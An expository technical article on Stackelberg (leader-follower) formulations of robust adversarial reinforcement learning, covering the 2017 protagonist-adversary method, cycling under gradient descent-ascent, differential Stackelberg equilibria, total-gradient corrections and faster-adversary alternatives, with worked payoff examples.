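# Stackelberg (leader-follower) formulations of robust adversarial reinforcement learning

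## The protagonist, the adversary and the order of their moves

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning is a method for training control software to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. It trains two learners together: a protagonist, which learns a task such as making a simulated robot walk, and an adversary, which learns to disturb it, for instance by pushing the robot's feet. Most work on the method treats the pair as players in a simultaneous game, where each chooses without knowing the other's choice. In Stackelberg formulations, the protagonist commits first, taking into account how the adversary will respond. These formulations are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described a market in which one firm moves before its competitors.

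### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step a program observes the state of its environment (joint angles and velocities, for a walking robot), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that links states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and the letter θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable weights. The return is the total reward over an episode, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training aims to raise the expected return:

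J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Policy-gradient methods do this in small steps. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes, use the results to estimate which small change in θ would raise J fastest, and make that change. This assumes that the environment's rules stay the same from one batch to the next, which is no longer true when a second agent is also learning. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a learner may treat other agents as part of its environment only while their policies are frozen.

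### The 2017 method

Policies trained in simulation often fail elsewhere because the simulator has the wrong friction, the wrong masses or some other unanticipated error. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used an idea from H-infinity control, which designs controllers for worst-case disturbances. They treated modelling errors as extra forces. Higher friction than the simulator assumes, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the contact points. A policy that withstands every force of a given size should then cope with many errors at once. Sampling all possible forces is impractical, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second network to find the damaging ones.

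Write ψ for the adversary's parameters. At every time step both networks observe the state, the protagonist takes its action, and the adversary applies its force. The simulator then advances and pays the protagonist a reward r and the adversary −r. The expected return now depends on both sets of parameters, and the protagonist's problem becomes

max over θ of min over ψ of J(θ, ψ).

During training, the algorithm first holds ψ constant and updates θ for a set number of iterations, then holds θ constant and updates ψ. It repeats both phases many times.

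Pinto and colleagues tried this on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving forward as a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a "half-cheetah" and a two-legged walker. The adversary could push only at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot or the half-cheetah's torso and feet. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by the same optimiser without an adversary. On the four harder tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher average reward even with no disturbance. But the single best adversarially trained policy beat the best policy trained without an adversary only on the half-cheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the walker (5,854 against 5,418). It tied on the pole and scored slightly lower on the swimmer and the hopper. Adversarially trained policies also lost less reward when the robot's mass or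 the ground friction changed at test time.

When the adversary's force limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, the protagonist trains on progressively worse episodes. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from completing the task.

Recent work still alternates between the players, freezing one while training the other. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies this scheme to small unmanned aircraft with a newer optimiser. *UACER* (2025) starts from the same scheme and proposes a more stable way to estimate values during adversarial training.

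### Best responses that never settle

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as with the rewards r and −r above. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not be opposites, so an adversary could be penalized for making the task impossible. A best response is a player's optimal choice given the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

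Such a pair may not exist if neither player can randomize over actions. In the following zero-sum game, the protagonist picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and the entries are the protagonist's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 |

The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one without randomisation, because in every cell one player gains by switching. At top-left the protagonist earns 3, so the adversary switches to right, which cuts the payoff to 0. The protagonist then switches to bottom and earns 2. The adversary responds by switching to left, which cuts the payoff to 1, and the protagonist switches back to top, returning the players to top-left.

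Garrido-Merchán traces the same loop in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Learners that can represent only deterministic policies will keep cycling until training stops. Their learning curves may look flat, which an engineer could easily mistake for convergence.

An equilibrium does exist in the table once the players may randomise. The protagonist plays top a quarter of the time, the adversary plays left half of the time, and the expected payoff is 1.5. Knowing that this point exists does not mean that gradient-based learners will reach it. The standard procedure is gradient descent-ascent, in which each player follows its own gradient and treats the other as fixed. With a step size η,

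θ ← θ + η ∂J/∂θ and ψ ← ψ − η ∂J/∂ψ.

Let p be the probability of top and q the probability of left. The expected payoff in the table is then

J(p, q) = 4pq − 2p − q + 2.

The protagonist's gradient is 4q − 2, so p rises whenever q is above one half. The adversary moves against its own gradient, 4p − 1, so q falls whenever p is above one quarter. From a starting point near the equilibrium, the pair (p, q) circles it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance to the equilibrium stays constant. If both players step simultaneously with step size η, the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + 16η²) per step. If they take small steps in turn, the orbit stays bounded but does not converge to the equilibrium.

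Gradient descent on a single function cannot cycle like this if its steps are small, because each step lowers the function's value. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, explain that the joint update of two opposed players need not be the gradient of any one function, so the process can end in a limit cycle instead of at a point. A table with four cells proves only that cycling is possible. Whether cycling is what goes wrong when two neural networks train against each other is an empirical question.

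### Leader and follower

In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first by committing to a strategy, and the follower observes that strategy and responds to it. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) gives the usual definition, in which the leader optimises its own objective, assuming the follower will play a best response.

Suppose the protagonist leads in the table. If it commits to top, the adversary will reply with right and the protagonist will get 0. If it commits to bottom, the adversary will reply with left and the protagonist will get 1, so it chooses bottom. If the adversary leads instead, it chooses right, because the protagonist would then get 2, rather than the 3 it would get after left. Either way, the players stop switching in response to each other, because the leader cannot revise its choice after the reply. But the protagonist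 gets 1 when it leads and 2 when the adversary leads. The order matters for general payoffs, though Jin and colleagues note that it makes no difference when the payoff is convex in the minimising player's variables and concave in the maximising player's.

This order differs from the alternating phases of the 2017 method, in which the protagonist and the adversary take turns to update but neither leads. On its turn, the protagonist improves against the adversary's current parameters as if they were fixed. A leader would instead choose its step by accounting for how ψ will change in response to a change in θ.

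### Three complaints about the simultaneous game

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, raised three objections to the established formulation.

The first concerns timing. Developers settle on a policy before it meets conditions they could not foresee. Nash equilibrium, the usual target in this literature, does not represent this order. Pinto and colleagues had treated the order as immaterial, citing a result that in their kind of game the max-min value equals the min-max value. Huang and colleagues reply that this equality does not generally hold for neural networks. The return is neither convex nor concave in a network's weights, so the two values can differ, as they do in the table when each player must choose a single row or column. Jin and colleagues had already made the same argument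 for image classifiers and other systems trained against attack, where someone picks the classifier before the attacker picks the noise.

This is a good argument about which solution to aim for, but it does not establish how large the gap between the two values is for an actual robot controller. If the gap is small, the correction matters little in practice. The follower's best response represents the worst conditions a finished policy might meet, although real conditions such as friction and weather do not respond to the policy.

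The second complaint is that the zero-sum game makes agents too cautious. An adversary that gains whatever the protagonist loses does best in an environment that no policy can solve, so the protagonist either becomes too conservative or learns nothing useful. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found signs of this in a simulated running task. In a sample of 50,000 training steps under the standard adversary, the runner's states were scattered towards failure, with a low torso, poor balance and almost no speed. When the adversary attacked less strongly in states where the runner was already close to falling, returns rose and varied less across five random seeds. When it attacked harder in those states, training became much less stable.

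Moving first does not make the protagonist less cautious. A protagonist that leads against a zero-sum adversary always plans for the most damaging reply, which is about as cautious as planning can be. Reducing this caution requires either limiting the adversary's strength or changing its reward, and changing its reward makes the game general-sum.

The third complaint is unstable training. As the adversary learns, the protagonist's environment keeps shifting, and gradient descent-ascent does not account for this. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) had already shown that the alternating scheme can destabilise even linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest models in control theory. Later, *UACER* lists instability and poor convergence among the drawbacks of alternating updates, and *Taming the Adversary*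 (2026) reports that the adversary converges before the protagonist does and its disturbances become too aggressive.

Pinto and colleagues, however, listed better training stability among the advantages of their method. Their claim is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues. Pinto and colleagues compared rewards across many random seeds and found that adversarial training gave more dependable results than training without an adversary. Huang and colleagues are concerned with how training proceeds once an adversary is present, and whether another update rule would make it steadier.

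"Instability" also covers several problems that need different solutions. The parameters may circle an equilibrium, as in the table. One learner may learn faster than the other, or the adversary may make the task impossible, after which the protagonist's gradient provides little information. Anticipating the adversary's response is aimed most directly at the circling.

### What a leader-follower method has to show

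Huang and colleagues changed two things together. They made the protagonist a leader whose gradient allows for the adversary's response, and they gave the adversary a general-sum objective that also rewards it for keeping the task solvable. A good result for the package cannot by itself reveal which change produced it. The case for the approach therefore turns on three questions:

1. Does the ordering stop cycling? A leader that commits once ends the chase in the table. Neural networks train by many small and noisy steps, and the follower is rarely at its exact best response when the leader updates.
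2. What limits the adversary? Candidates include a cap on its force and a payoff that falls when no policy could succeed. Either could be added to a simultaneous game as well.
3. Does the result beat simultaneous training? A fair test keeps the adversary's powers and objective the same and changes only the protagonist's update rule.

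## What equilibrium theory says about moving first

### The robust problem in two levels

A protagonist that moves first has to solve one optimisation problem with another inside it, which mathematicians call a bilevel programme. Let J(θ, ψ) be the protagonist's expected return, as before, and let G(θ, ψ) be whatever the adversary maximises. The protagonist then solves

max over θ of J(θ, ψ), where ψ maximises G(θ, ψ) for that θ.

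In a zero-sum game, the adversary's objective G is −J, and the programme is a max-min problem. Huang and colleagues leave G open so that they can give the adversary other objectives. Garrido-Merchán describes such programmes as nested training loops, in which the inner loop trains the follower to convergence against the leader's current parameters and the outer loop then updates the leader. Running both loops at the same rate gives the simultaneous game, which can have a different solution.

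The programme is incomplete when the adversary has several best responses. Let R(θ) be the set of them. The optimistic convention assumes that the adversary picks the member of R(θ) that suits the protagonist best, and the pessimistic convention assumes the one that suits it least. Huang and colleagues use the pessimistic convention, which is the natural one for robustness. In their definition, θ* is the leader's part of a Stackelberg equilibrium if

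worst J(θ*, ψ) over ψ in R(θ*) ≥ worst J(θ, ψ) over ψ in R(θ), for every θ,

and the follower's part is a response from R(θ*).

In a zero-sum game both conventions give the same value, because responses that are equally good for the adversary are equally bad for the protagonist. In a general-sum game the two values can differ. For example, an adversary might maximise regret, the gap between the best achievable return in an environment and the protagonist's return there. If the best achievable returns in two environments are 10 and 6, and the protagonist earns 5 and 1 respectively, the regret is 5 in both. The adversary is indifferent between the two environments, but the protagonist earns more in the first.

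*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) proves that finite games whose players may be risk-averse always have an optimistic equilibrium but may not have a pessimistic one. For zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues show that a global solution exists whenever the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. A pure Nash equilibrium may not exist under these conditions, even when the payoff is smooth. For example, the game J = sin(θ + ψ) has none, because the protagonist can improve its payoff unless J is already 1, and the adversary can then lower J by changing ψ. If the protagonist leads, the adversary can answer any θ with a ψ that brings J down to −1. Every θ is therefore an equilibrium commitment, so knowing that an equilibrium exists does not help to choose a policy.

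### A local definition for gradient-based training

Finding a global solution is NP-hard in general, as Jin and colleagues note, so gradient methods search for local solutions instead. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) proposes a local solution concept called the differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose that near some point the adversary's best response is unique and varies smoothly with θ, and call it r(θ). The leader's return then depends on θ alone, and its slope is the total gradient:

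dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dr/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂ψ.

Ordinary policy gradient leaves out the last part, the correction term. It multiplies the shift in the adversary's response by the effect of that shift on the protagonist's return. The implicit function theorem gives the shift in terms of the adversary's own second derivatives, provided that the matrix ∂²G/∂ψ² has an inverse:

dr/dθ = −(∂²G/∂ψ²)⁻¹ ∂²G/∂ψ∂θ.

A pair (θ*, ψ*) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if it meets these conditions:

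- For the protagonist, the total gradient is zero, and J(θ, r(θ)) curves downward in every direction at θ*.
- For the adversary, ∂G/∂ψ is zero, and G curves downward in every direction of ψ at ψ*.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) explicitly includes the adversary's curvature condition. The 2019 definition, which Huang and colleagues adopt, requires only of the adversary that ∂G/∂ψ be zero, although the 2019 analysis assumes the curvature elsewhere. Without the curvature condition, ψ* may be the adversary's worst choice. In the zero-sum game J = −θ² − ψ², the point (0, 0) satisfies every other condition, but ψ = 0 is the mildest disturbance available.

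In a zero-sum game, the adversary's best response minimizes J, so ∂J/∂ψ is zero there and the correction term in the leader's gradient vanishes. The leader's gradient therefore differs from a simultaneous player's only when the adversary has not yet reached its best response. The equilibria of the leader-follower and simultaneous games differ only in their second-order conditions.

To state those conditions, let A be the matrix of second derivatives of J in θ, C the matrix of second derivatives in ψ, and B the matrix of mixed derivatives. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game needs both ordinary gradients to be zero, C to be positive definite (J curves upward in every direction of ψ) and

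A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ

to be negative definite. This last matrix is the curvature of J along the adversary's response.

Jin and colleagues independently developed a similar idea for zero-sum games, the local minimax point. Each player may change its strategy only slightly, and the leader judges each change by the follower's best reply within a small neighbourhood. This neighbourhood may be larger than the leader's, but it must shrink to zero as the leader's does. Their leader minimises the payoff, so their results apply to a protagonist once the sign of J is reversed. If C is invertible, their strict local minimax points are exactly the differential Stackelberg equilibria. A local minimax point may still exist when C is not invertible, even though the differential definition then fails.

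Such failures are normal when the adversary is a network of rectified linear units. Doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so J is flat along that direction and C has no inverse. Fiez and Ratliff point to a theorem that in almost all smooth zero-sum games, every local Stackelberg equilibrium is also a differential one. The theorem doesn't rule out these failures because it covers smooth functions in general, and the returns of neural networks are a special family.

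### Nash points are Stackelberg points, but not the reverse

At a differential Nash equilibrium, both ordinary gradients are zero, A is negative definite and C is positive definite, so each player is at a local optimum as long as the other does not change. Fiez and colleagues proved that every stable differential Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game is also a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. This follows because B C⁻¹ Bᵀ is positive semidefinite when C is positive definite, and subtracting it from a negative definite A leaves a negative definite matrix. The adversary's reply can only make a deviation worse for the protagonist, so a protagonist with no reason to deviate against a fixed adversary has no reason to deviate against one that responds.

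The same argument explains why the converse fails. An adversary's reply can deter a move that would have paid against a fixed adversary. With its sign reversed, an example from Jin and colleagues is

J = θ² − 5θψ + ψ².

At (0, 0), if the adversary stays put, J is θ² and the protagonist gains by moving in either direction, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. But the adversary's best response to θ is ψ = 2.5θ, which makes J equal to −5.25θ². Any move by the protagonist therefore lowers J once the adversary responds, and (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A walking robot could face a similar situation if a longer stride were faster against the current pushes but let the adversary topple it by pushing elsewhere. A leader would keep the shorter stride, while a simultaneous learner would tend to lengthen it.

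The two sets of equilibria coincide if J is concave in θ, because A alone then rules out such incentives to deviate. There is no reason to expect J to be concave in θ when the policy is a neural network.

Simultaneous gradient play can also reach Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. Fiez and colleagues built a smooth zero-sum game in which it converges to two of them. They also proved that when each player has a single parameter, any stable resting point of simultaneous play that is not a Nash equilibrium is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, as long as the follower's curvature condition holds. This guarantee does not extend to more parameters, although they found exceptions hard to produce with randomly generated matrices. So a protagonist trained in the ordinary way may reach a Stackelberg equilibrium without computing a correction term.

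### Whether leading pays

Huang and colleagues cite a proposition, adapted from a textbook by Başar and Olsder, that gives a condition under which moving first does not hurt the protagonist. If the adversary has exactly one best response to every θ, the protagonist's return at any Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as its return at the best Nash equilibrium. This is because the protagonist could always commit to its part of the best Nash equilibrium, and the adversary would then have to play its own part, which is its only best response. The protagonist can therefore secure the Nash return and may do better.

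This result can fail when the adversary has more than one best response. Suppose the protagonist has only one policy available, and the adversary is indifferent between two disturbances that leave the protagonist with 2 and 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the protagonist's best Nash payoff is 2, but its Stackelberg value under the pessimistic convention is 0. The regret-maximising adversary above is indifferent between two environments, so such ties can arise in the kind of game for which Huang and colleagues invoke the result. Ties matter only when the tied disturbances give the protagonist different payoffs, so several sets of weights that produce the same disturbance are not a problem.

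In zero-sum games, how the adversary breaks ties does not affect the protagonist's return, but the protagonist also gains nothing over a Nash equilibrium by moving first. Suppose that (θ*, ψ*) is a Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point in this setting. The return J(θ*, ψ*) is the least the protagonist can get from θ*, so the best commitment guarantees at least that much. It is also the most the protagonist can get against ψ*, so no commitment can guarantee more. The best commitment therefore guarantees exactly the Nash value.

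If no saddle point exists, the proposition has no Nash return to compare with, and a different inequality takes over:

max over θ of min over ψ of J ≤ min over ψ of max over θ of J.

The player that moves second can adapt to the first player's choice, so leading with a fixed choice is never better than following and may be worse. In the earlier payoff table, the protagonist gets 1 by leading this way and 2 by following. If it leads by committing to its equilibrium mixture instead, it gets 1.5, because the adversary sees the probabilities but not the action drawn from them.

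The claim that leading helps also holds in general-sum games with finitely many actions if the leader can randomise. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the range of payoffs a leader can get by committing to a mixed strategy is at least as high as its range in Nash equilibria, and also in correlated equilibria, where the players act on signals from a common random source. Their earlier paper, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), shows that the leader's range is a single number except in degenerate games. Ties therefore seldom affect what a leader can achieve in a finite game if it may randomise freely.

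A protagonist usually cannot randomise so freely. A policy that outputs a probability for each action can represent the mixture in the table, but many robot controllers draw each action from a single bell-shaped distribution. Such a controller cannot mix passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without sometimes choosing the middle.

Higher returns are thus a poor reason to make the protagonist the leader in a zero-sum formulation. The better reason, which Huang and colleagues point to, is that leading matches deployment, where the policy is fixed before the disturbance is known. In the table, a choice made in advance can guarantee at most 1, whereas getting 2 would require choosing the policy after seeing the disturbance. Leading is therefore the right formulation for the protagonist, even though its solution may have a lower value.

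### Where the adversary is indifferent

The local definition assumes that the adversary's response changes smoothly, but the best commitment often lies exactly where the adversary is about to switch from one response to another.

In a zero-sum game, such a switch puts a kink in the leader's return. If the protagonist commits to top with probability p in the payoff table, its return is 1 + 2p when the adversary plays left and 2 − 2p when the adversary plays right. The adversary picks whichever is smaller, so the return rises until p = ¼ and falls afterwards. The optimum is at the kink, where the slope changes from 2 to −2.

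Jin and colleagues give an example with continuous choices, which with the sign reversed reads

J = cos ψ − 0.2θψ.

Let the protagonist's parameter θ range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's parameter ψ from −2π to 2π. At θ = 0, the adversary is indifferent between ψ = π and ψ = −π, which both give a return of −1. If θ rises, the adversary prefers a response near π, and if θ falls, it prefers one near −π. Either change lowers the return below −1, so θ = 0 is the best commitment. However, the protagonist's gradient at θ = 0 is about −0.63 against ψ = π and 0.63 against ψ = −π, so this global Stackelberg equilibrium does not satisfy the local conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium. Jin and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if all of the adversary's local optima are equally good and sharply curved, but a deep network adversary is not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

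In a general-sum game, the leader's return can jump. Garrido-Merchán gives the following example, in which each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower's first action | Follower's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's first action** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader's second action** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader's first action gives it a higher payoff than its second whatever the follower does. In the simultaneous game the leader therefore plays its first action, the follower replies with its own first action, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing its first action with probability p, the follower's expected payoff is p from its first action and 1 − p from its second. The follower therefore prefers its second action when p is below one half, which gives the leader 3 + p, and its first when p is above one half, which gives the leader only 1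 + p.

As p passes one half, the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.5. Under the optimistic convention, the best commitment is p = ½, which gives the leader 3.5, or 1.5 more than it gets in the simultaneous game. Under the pessimistic convention there is no best commitment, because the leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes by staying just below one half but gets only 1.5 at one half. The optimistic assumption does little harm here, since a leader at p = 0.49 makes the follower strictly prefer the favourable response and still gets 3.49. Sinha calls such a response inducible and gives examples in which the favourable response is not inducible. In one, a risk-averse leader wants the follower to mix two actions evenly, but the follower mixes only when exactly indifferent and otherwise picks a single action.

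Gradient ascent does badly in Garrido-Merchán's game. The slope of the leader's payoff is 1 on both sides of the jump. Between switches the follower's response is constant, so the correction term is zero and the total gradient equals the ordinary one. At p = ½ the total gradient does not exist, because the follower's payoff is linear in its own probabilities and the second derivative that the leader would have to invert is therefore zero. A leader that starts at p = 0.3 and climbs in small steps will pass the jump and continue to p = 1, where it earns 2, the same as if it were not the leader.

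### Smoothing the adversary's response

The remedy is to make the follower change its mind gradually. Sinha adds to the follower's objective a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over its actions. With a bonus of weight τ, the follower in the example plays its second action with probability

s = 1 / (1 + exp((2p − 1)/τ)).

This is close to 1 when p is well below one half, close to 0 when p is well above it, and smooth in between. The follower's second derivative is no longer zero, so the formula for dr/dθ works. The leader now earns 1 + p + 2s, and the slope of its payoff is

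1 − 4s(1 − s)/τ.

The 1 is the ordinary gradient, and the rest is the correction term. The correction is negligible when p is far from one half, but it grows as p gets closer until it cancels the ordinary gradient, so the leader stops before p reaches one half. With τ = 0.1, a leader that starts at p = 0.3 settles at about p = 0.32 and earns about 3.27. With τ = 0.01, it settles at about 0.47 and earns about 3.47.

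Less smoothing brings the leader closer to the true optimum of 3.5 but makes the gradient harder to use. At p = ½ the slope is −9 for τ = 0.1 and −99 for τ = 0.01. A leader that takes finite steps and estimates its gradient from samples could easily miss this narrow, steep region or take too large a step inside it. In the zero-sum payoff table, smoothing doesn't change the best commitment, p = ¼, or its payoff of 1.5, and it replaces the kink there with a slope of zero.

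Smoothing does not remove the other local maximum. With τ = 0.1, a leader that starts above about p = 0.68 still moves to p = 1 and earns about 2. Sinha's guarantee that the smoothed problem yields nearly the best commitment therefore assumes that the gradient method finds the global optimum. Sinha also proves that even approximate solutions are NP-hard to compute in these games. In tests on synthetic security games with a one-hour limit, the gradient method and a mathematical programming solver reached similar leader payoffs on small and medium instances, and neither was consistently better on the largest.

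Deep reinforcement learning often includes a form of this smoothing already, because many policy-gradient algorithms reward entropy to encourage exploration. An adversary trained with such a bonus will tend to shift its disturbances gradually as the protagonist changes. But the matrix that the leader has to invert can still be singular, because the bonus smooths only the adversary's behaviour, which stays the same when a unit's weights are rescaled. Huang and colleagues therefore also use damping, which adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal.

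## Mathematical analysis of whether anticipation stops cycling

### Deriving the total gradient

A leader needs to know how the adversary's best response r(θ) shifts when θ changes. At a best response, no small change in ψ improves the adversary's objective G, so the slope of G is zero:

∂G/∂ψ = 0 at ψ = r(θ).

This holds for every θ in some neighbourhood, so the slope has to stay at zero as θ changes. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

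∂²G/∂ψ∂θ + (∂²G/∂ψ²) dr/dθ = 0.

The first term is the change in slope that the protagonist causes, and the second is the adjustment by which the adversary cancels it. Solving for dr/dθ, which requires ∂²G/∂ψ² to have an inverse, gives the implicit function theorem's formula stated earlier. Written out in full, the total gradient is therefore

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∂²G/∂ψ∂θ)ᵀ (∂²G/∂ψ²)⁻¹ ∂J/∂ψ.

During training the adversary is rarely at its best response, so the leader evaluates this formula at the current ψ instead. In a zero-sum game the result has a simple interpretation. With B and C again standing for the mixed second derivatives of J and those in ψ, the formula becomes

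∂J/∂θ − B C⁻¹ ∂J/∂ψ.

Newton's method, which uses curvature to step towards an optimum, would move the adversary from ψ to ψ − C⁻¹ ∂J/∂ψ. To a first approximation, the expression above is the protagonist's ordinary gradient at that new point. The protagonist therefore updates as if the adversary had already taken one Newton step towards its best response.

### Why the rotation disappears

Near a resting point, where neither player's update changes the parameters, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian determines how the parameters move. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, small displacements shrink and the point is stable. If any has a positive real part, some displacements grow. Nonzero imaginary parts make the parameters rotate around the point. This description is exact for infinitely small steps and a good approximation for small ones.

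The table gives the blocks of the Jacobian in a zero-sum game, where A is again the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to θ.

| | Effect of a change in θ | Effect of a change in ψ |
|---|---|---|
| **Protagonist's update, ordinary gradient** | A | B |
| **Protagonist's update, total gradient** | A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ | 0 |
| **Adversary's update** | −Bᵀ | −C |

Under gradient descent-ascent, each player's update depends on the other's parameters, and the two effects, B and −Bᵀ, have opposite signs. The adversary moves toward the protagonist while the protagonist moves away, which makes the parameters rotate.

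The total gradient replaces B with zero. Its ordinary part still contributes B, but differentiating the correction term with respect to ψ contributes −B C⁻¹ C, which is −B, plus a multiple of ∂J/∂ψ, which is zero at a resting point. Close to that point, the protagonist's update therefore does not depend on the adversary's current parameters, although the adversary still follows the protagonist.

The zero block makes the matrix block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks, A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ and −C. Both blocks are symmetric, so their eigenvalues are real and there is no rotation. Fiez and colleagues used this structure to prove that in a zero-sum game, every stable resting point of the leader-follower dynamics is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Stability requires both blocks to be negative definite, and those are the equilibrium's second-order conditions. Gradient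 descent-ascent has no such guarantee, and with equal learning rates it can settle at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

The argument holds only near the resting point. Farther away, ∂J/∂ψ is no longer zero, so the leader's update depends on ψ again and larger cycles remain possible. The argument also requires C to be invertible, so it does not apply to the payoff table used earlier to demonstrate cycling, which has C equal to zero. Damping avoids this problem, and in that game any positive damping constant makes the circular paths converge.

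### A worked example

Suppose the protagonist chooses θ to maximise, and the adversary chooses ψ to minimise,

f = 0.25θ² + θψ + 0.2ψ².

The only resting point is (0, 0). As in the earlier example from Jin and colleagues, it is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The adversary's best response to θ is ψ = −2.5θ, which reduces f to −θ².

Under gradient descent-ascent at equal rates, θ changes at the rate 0.5θ + ψ and ψ at the rate −θ − 0.4ψ. The eigenvalues are 0.05 ± 0.89i, so the parameters spiral outward. In the limit of small steps, each full turn increases their distance from the equilibrium by about 42%.

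For a leader, the correction term is

−(1/0.4)(θ + 0.4ψ) = −2.5θ − ψ.

Adding this to the ordinary gradient, 0.5θ + ψ, gives −2θ, which does not depend on ψ. The adversary updates as before, and the eigenvalues are now −2 and −0.4. From θ = 1 and ψ = 0, θ shrinks steadily to zero, while ψ falls to about −0.33 as the adversary responds to the positive θ, then returns to zero without crossing it.

The leader can anticipate only part of the response. An earlier method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), anticipates a single gradient step by the opponent. With a step of size s, the correction term in the example is −s(θ + 0.4ψ). The parameters spiral inward once s exceeds 0.1 and stop rotating once it exceeds about 1.9. Setting s = 2.5 reproduces the total gradient. Fiez and colleagues point out that LOLA has the same resting points as ordinary gradient play in zero-sum games and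 can still settle at some that are not Nash equilibria.

### A faster adversary as an alternative

In this example, the correction removes the effect of the adversary's lag from the protagonist's gradient. Let δ = ψ + 2.5θ be this lag, the gap between the adversary's current position and its best response. The ordinary gradient is −2θ + δ and the correction term is −δ, so their sum is −2θ. Ordinary training spirals outward because the protagonist tries to exploit the lag. When the lag is zero, the correction is also zero, and a leader and an ordinary learner take the same step.

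The same is true of every zero-sum game. In these games, anticipating the adversary's response gives the protagonist no information that a fully trained adversary would not, so training the adversary faster should work as well.

If the adversary learns τ times as fast as the protagonist, the eigenvalues of gradient descent-ascent in the example have sum 0.5 − 0.4τ and product 0.8τ. The equilibrium is therefore stable whenever τ is above 1.25.

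| Protagonist's update | Adversary's relative speed τ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1 | 0.05 ± 0.89i | Spirals outward |
| Ordinary gradient | 2 | −0.15 ± 1.26i | Spirals inward |
| Ordinary gradient | 10 | −1.75 ± 2.22i | Spirals inward |
| Ordinary gradient | 30 | −2.7 and −8.8 | Converges without rotation |
| Total gradient | 1 | −2 and −0.4 | Converges without rotation |

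With a faster adversary, the path in this game still rotates when τ is below about 22, and the protagonist has to take smaller steps. At τ = 2, the ordinary update converges only if the protagonist's step size is below about 0.19, whereas the leader's update at equal rates converges for any step size below 1. The advantage of a faster adversary is that it requires no second derivatives.

Fiez and Ratliff proved that the second remedy works in general for smooth zero-sum games. Each differential Stackelberg equilibrium has a finite ratio τ* above which gradient descent-ascent is stable at that point. Other resting points that meet some regularity conditions become unstable once the ratio is high enough. Earlier work, including that of Jin and colleagues, had established this only in the limit of an infinitely fast adversary. In one of Fiez and Ratliff's examples, a quadratic game with two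 parameters per player, the equilibrium is unstable at equal rates and stable at every ratio above 2.

Differential Nash equilibria are stable at any ratio, so the outward spiral occurs only around Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. Near a Nash equilibrium, the parameters may still rotate as they converge, and anticipation would shorten their path, but ordinary training with small enough steps also converges.

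Fiez and Ratliff show how to compute τ* from the second derivatives at the equilibrium. These derivatives aren't known before training, so in practice the ratio is one more setting to tune. Their result also means that a comparison between a leader and a simultaneous learner is incomplete unless the simultaneous learner is also trained against a faster adversary.

### Convergence with noisy gradients

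The eigenvalues describe updates that use exact gradients, but reinforcement learning estimates gradients from samples. Fiez and colleagues proved convergence for noisy updates in their 2019 analysis, later published as *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2020).

Their first result assumes that the follower plays an exact local best response at every step, while the leader follows a noisy estimate of its total gradient. The leader's parameters then converge with probability one to a local Stackelberg solution. The second is closer to real training, because both players take noisy gradient steps. In a zero-sum game the pair converges with probability one to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium under these conditions:

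- The follower's matrix of second derivatives has an inverse throughout the neighbourhood, and with θ fixed the follower would settle at r(θ).
- The leader learns more slowly than the follower, and the ratio of their step sizes goes to zero as training continues.
- Both step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that the players could still travel any distance.
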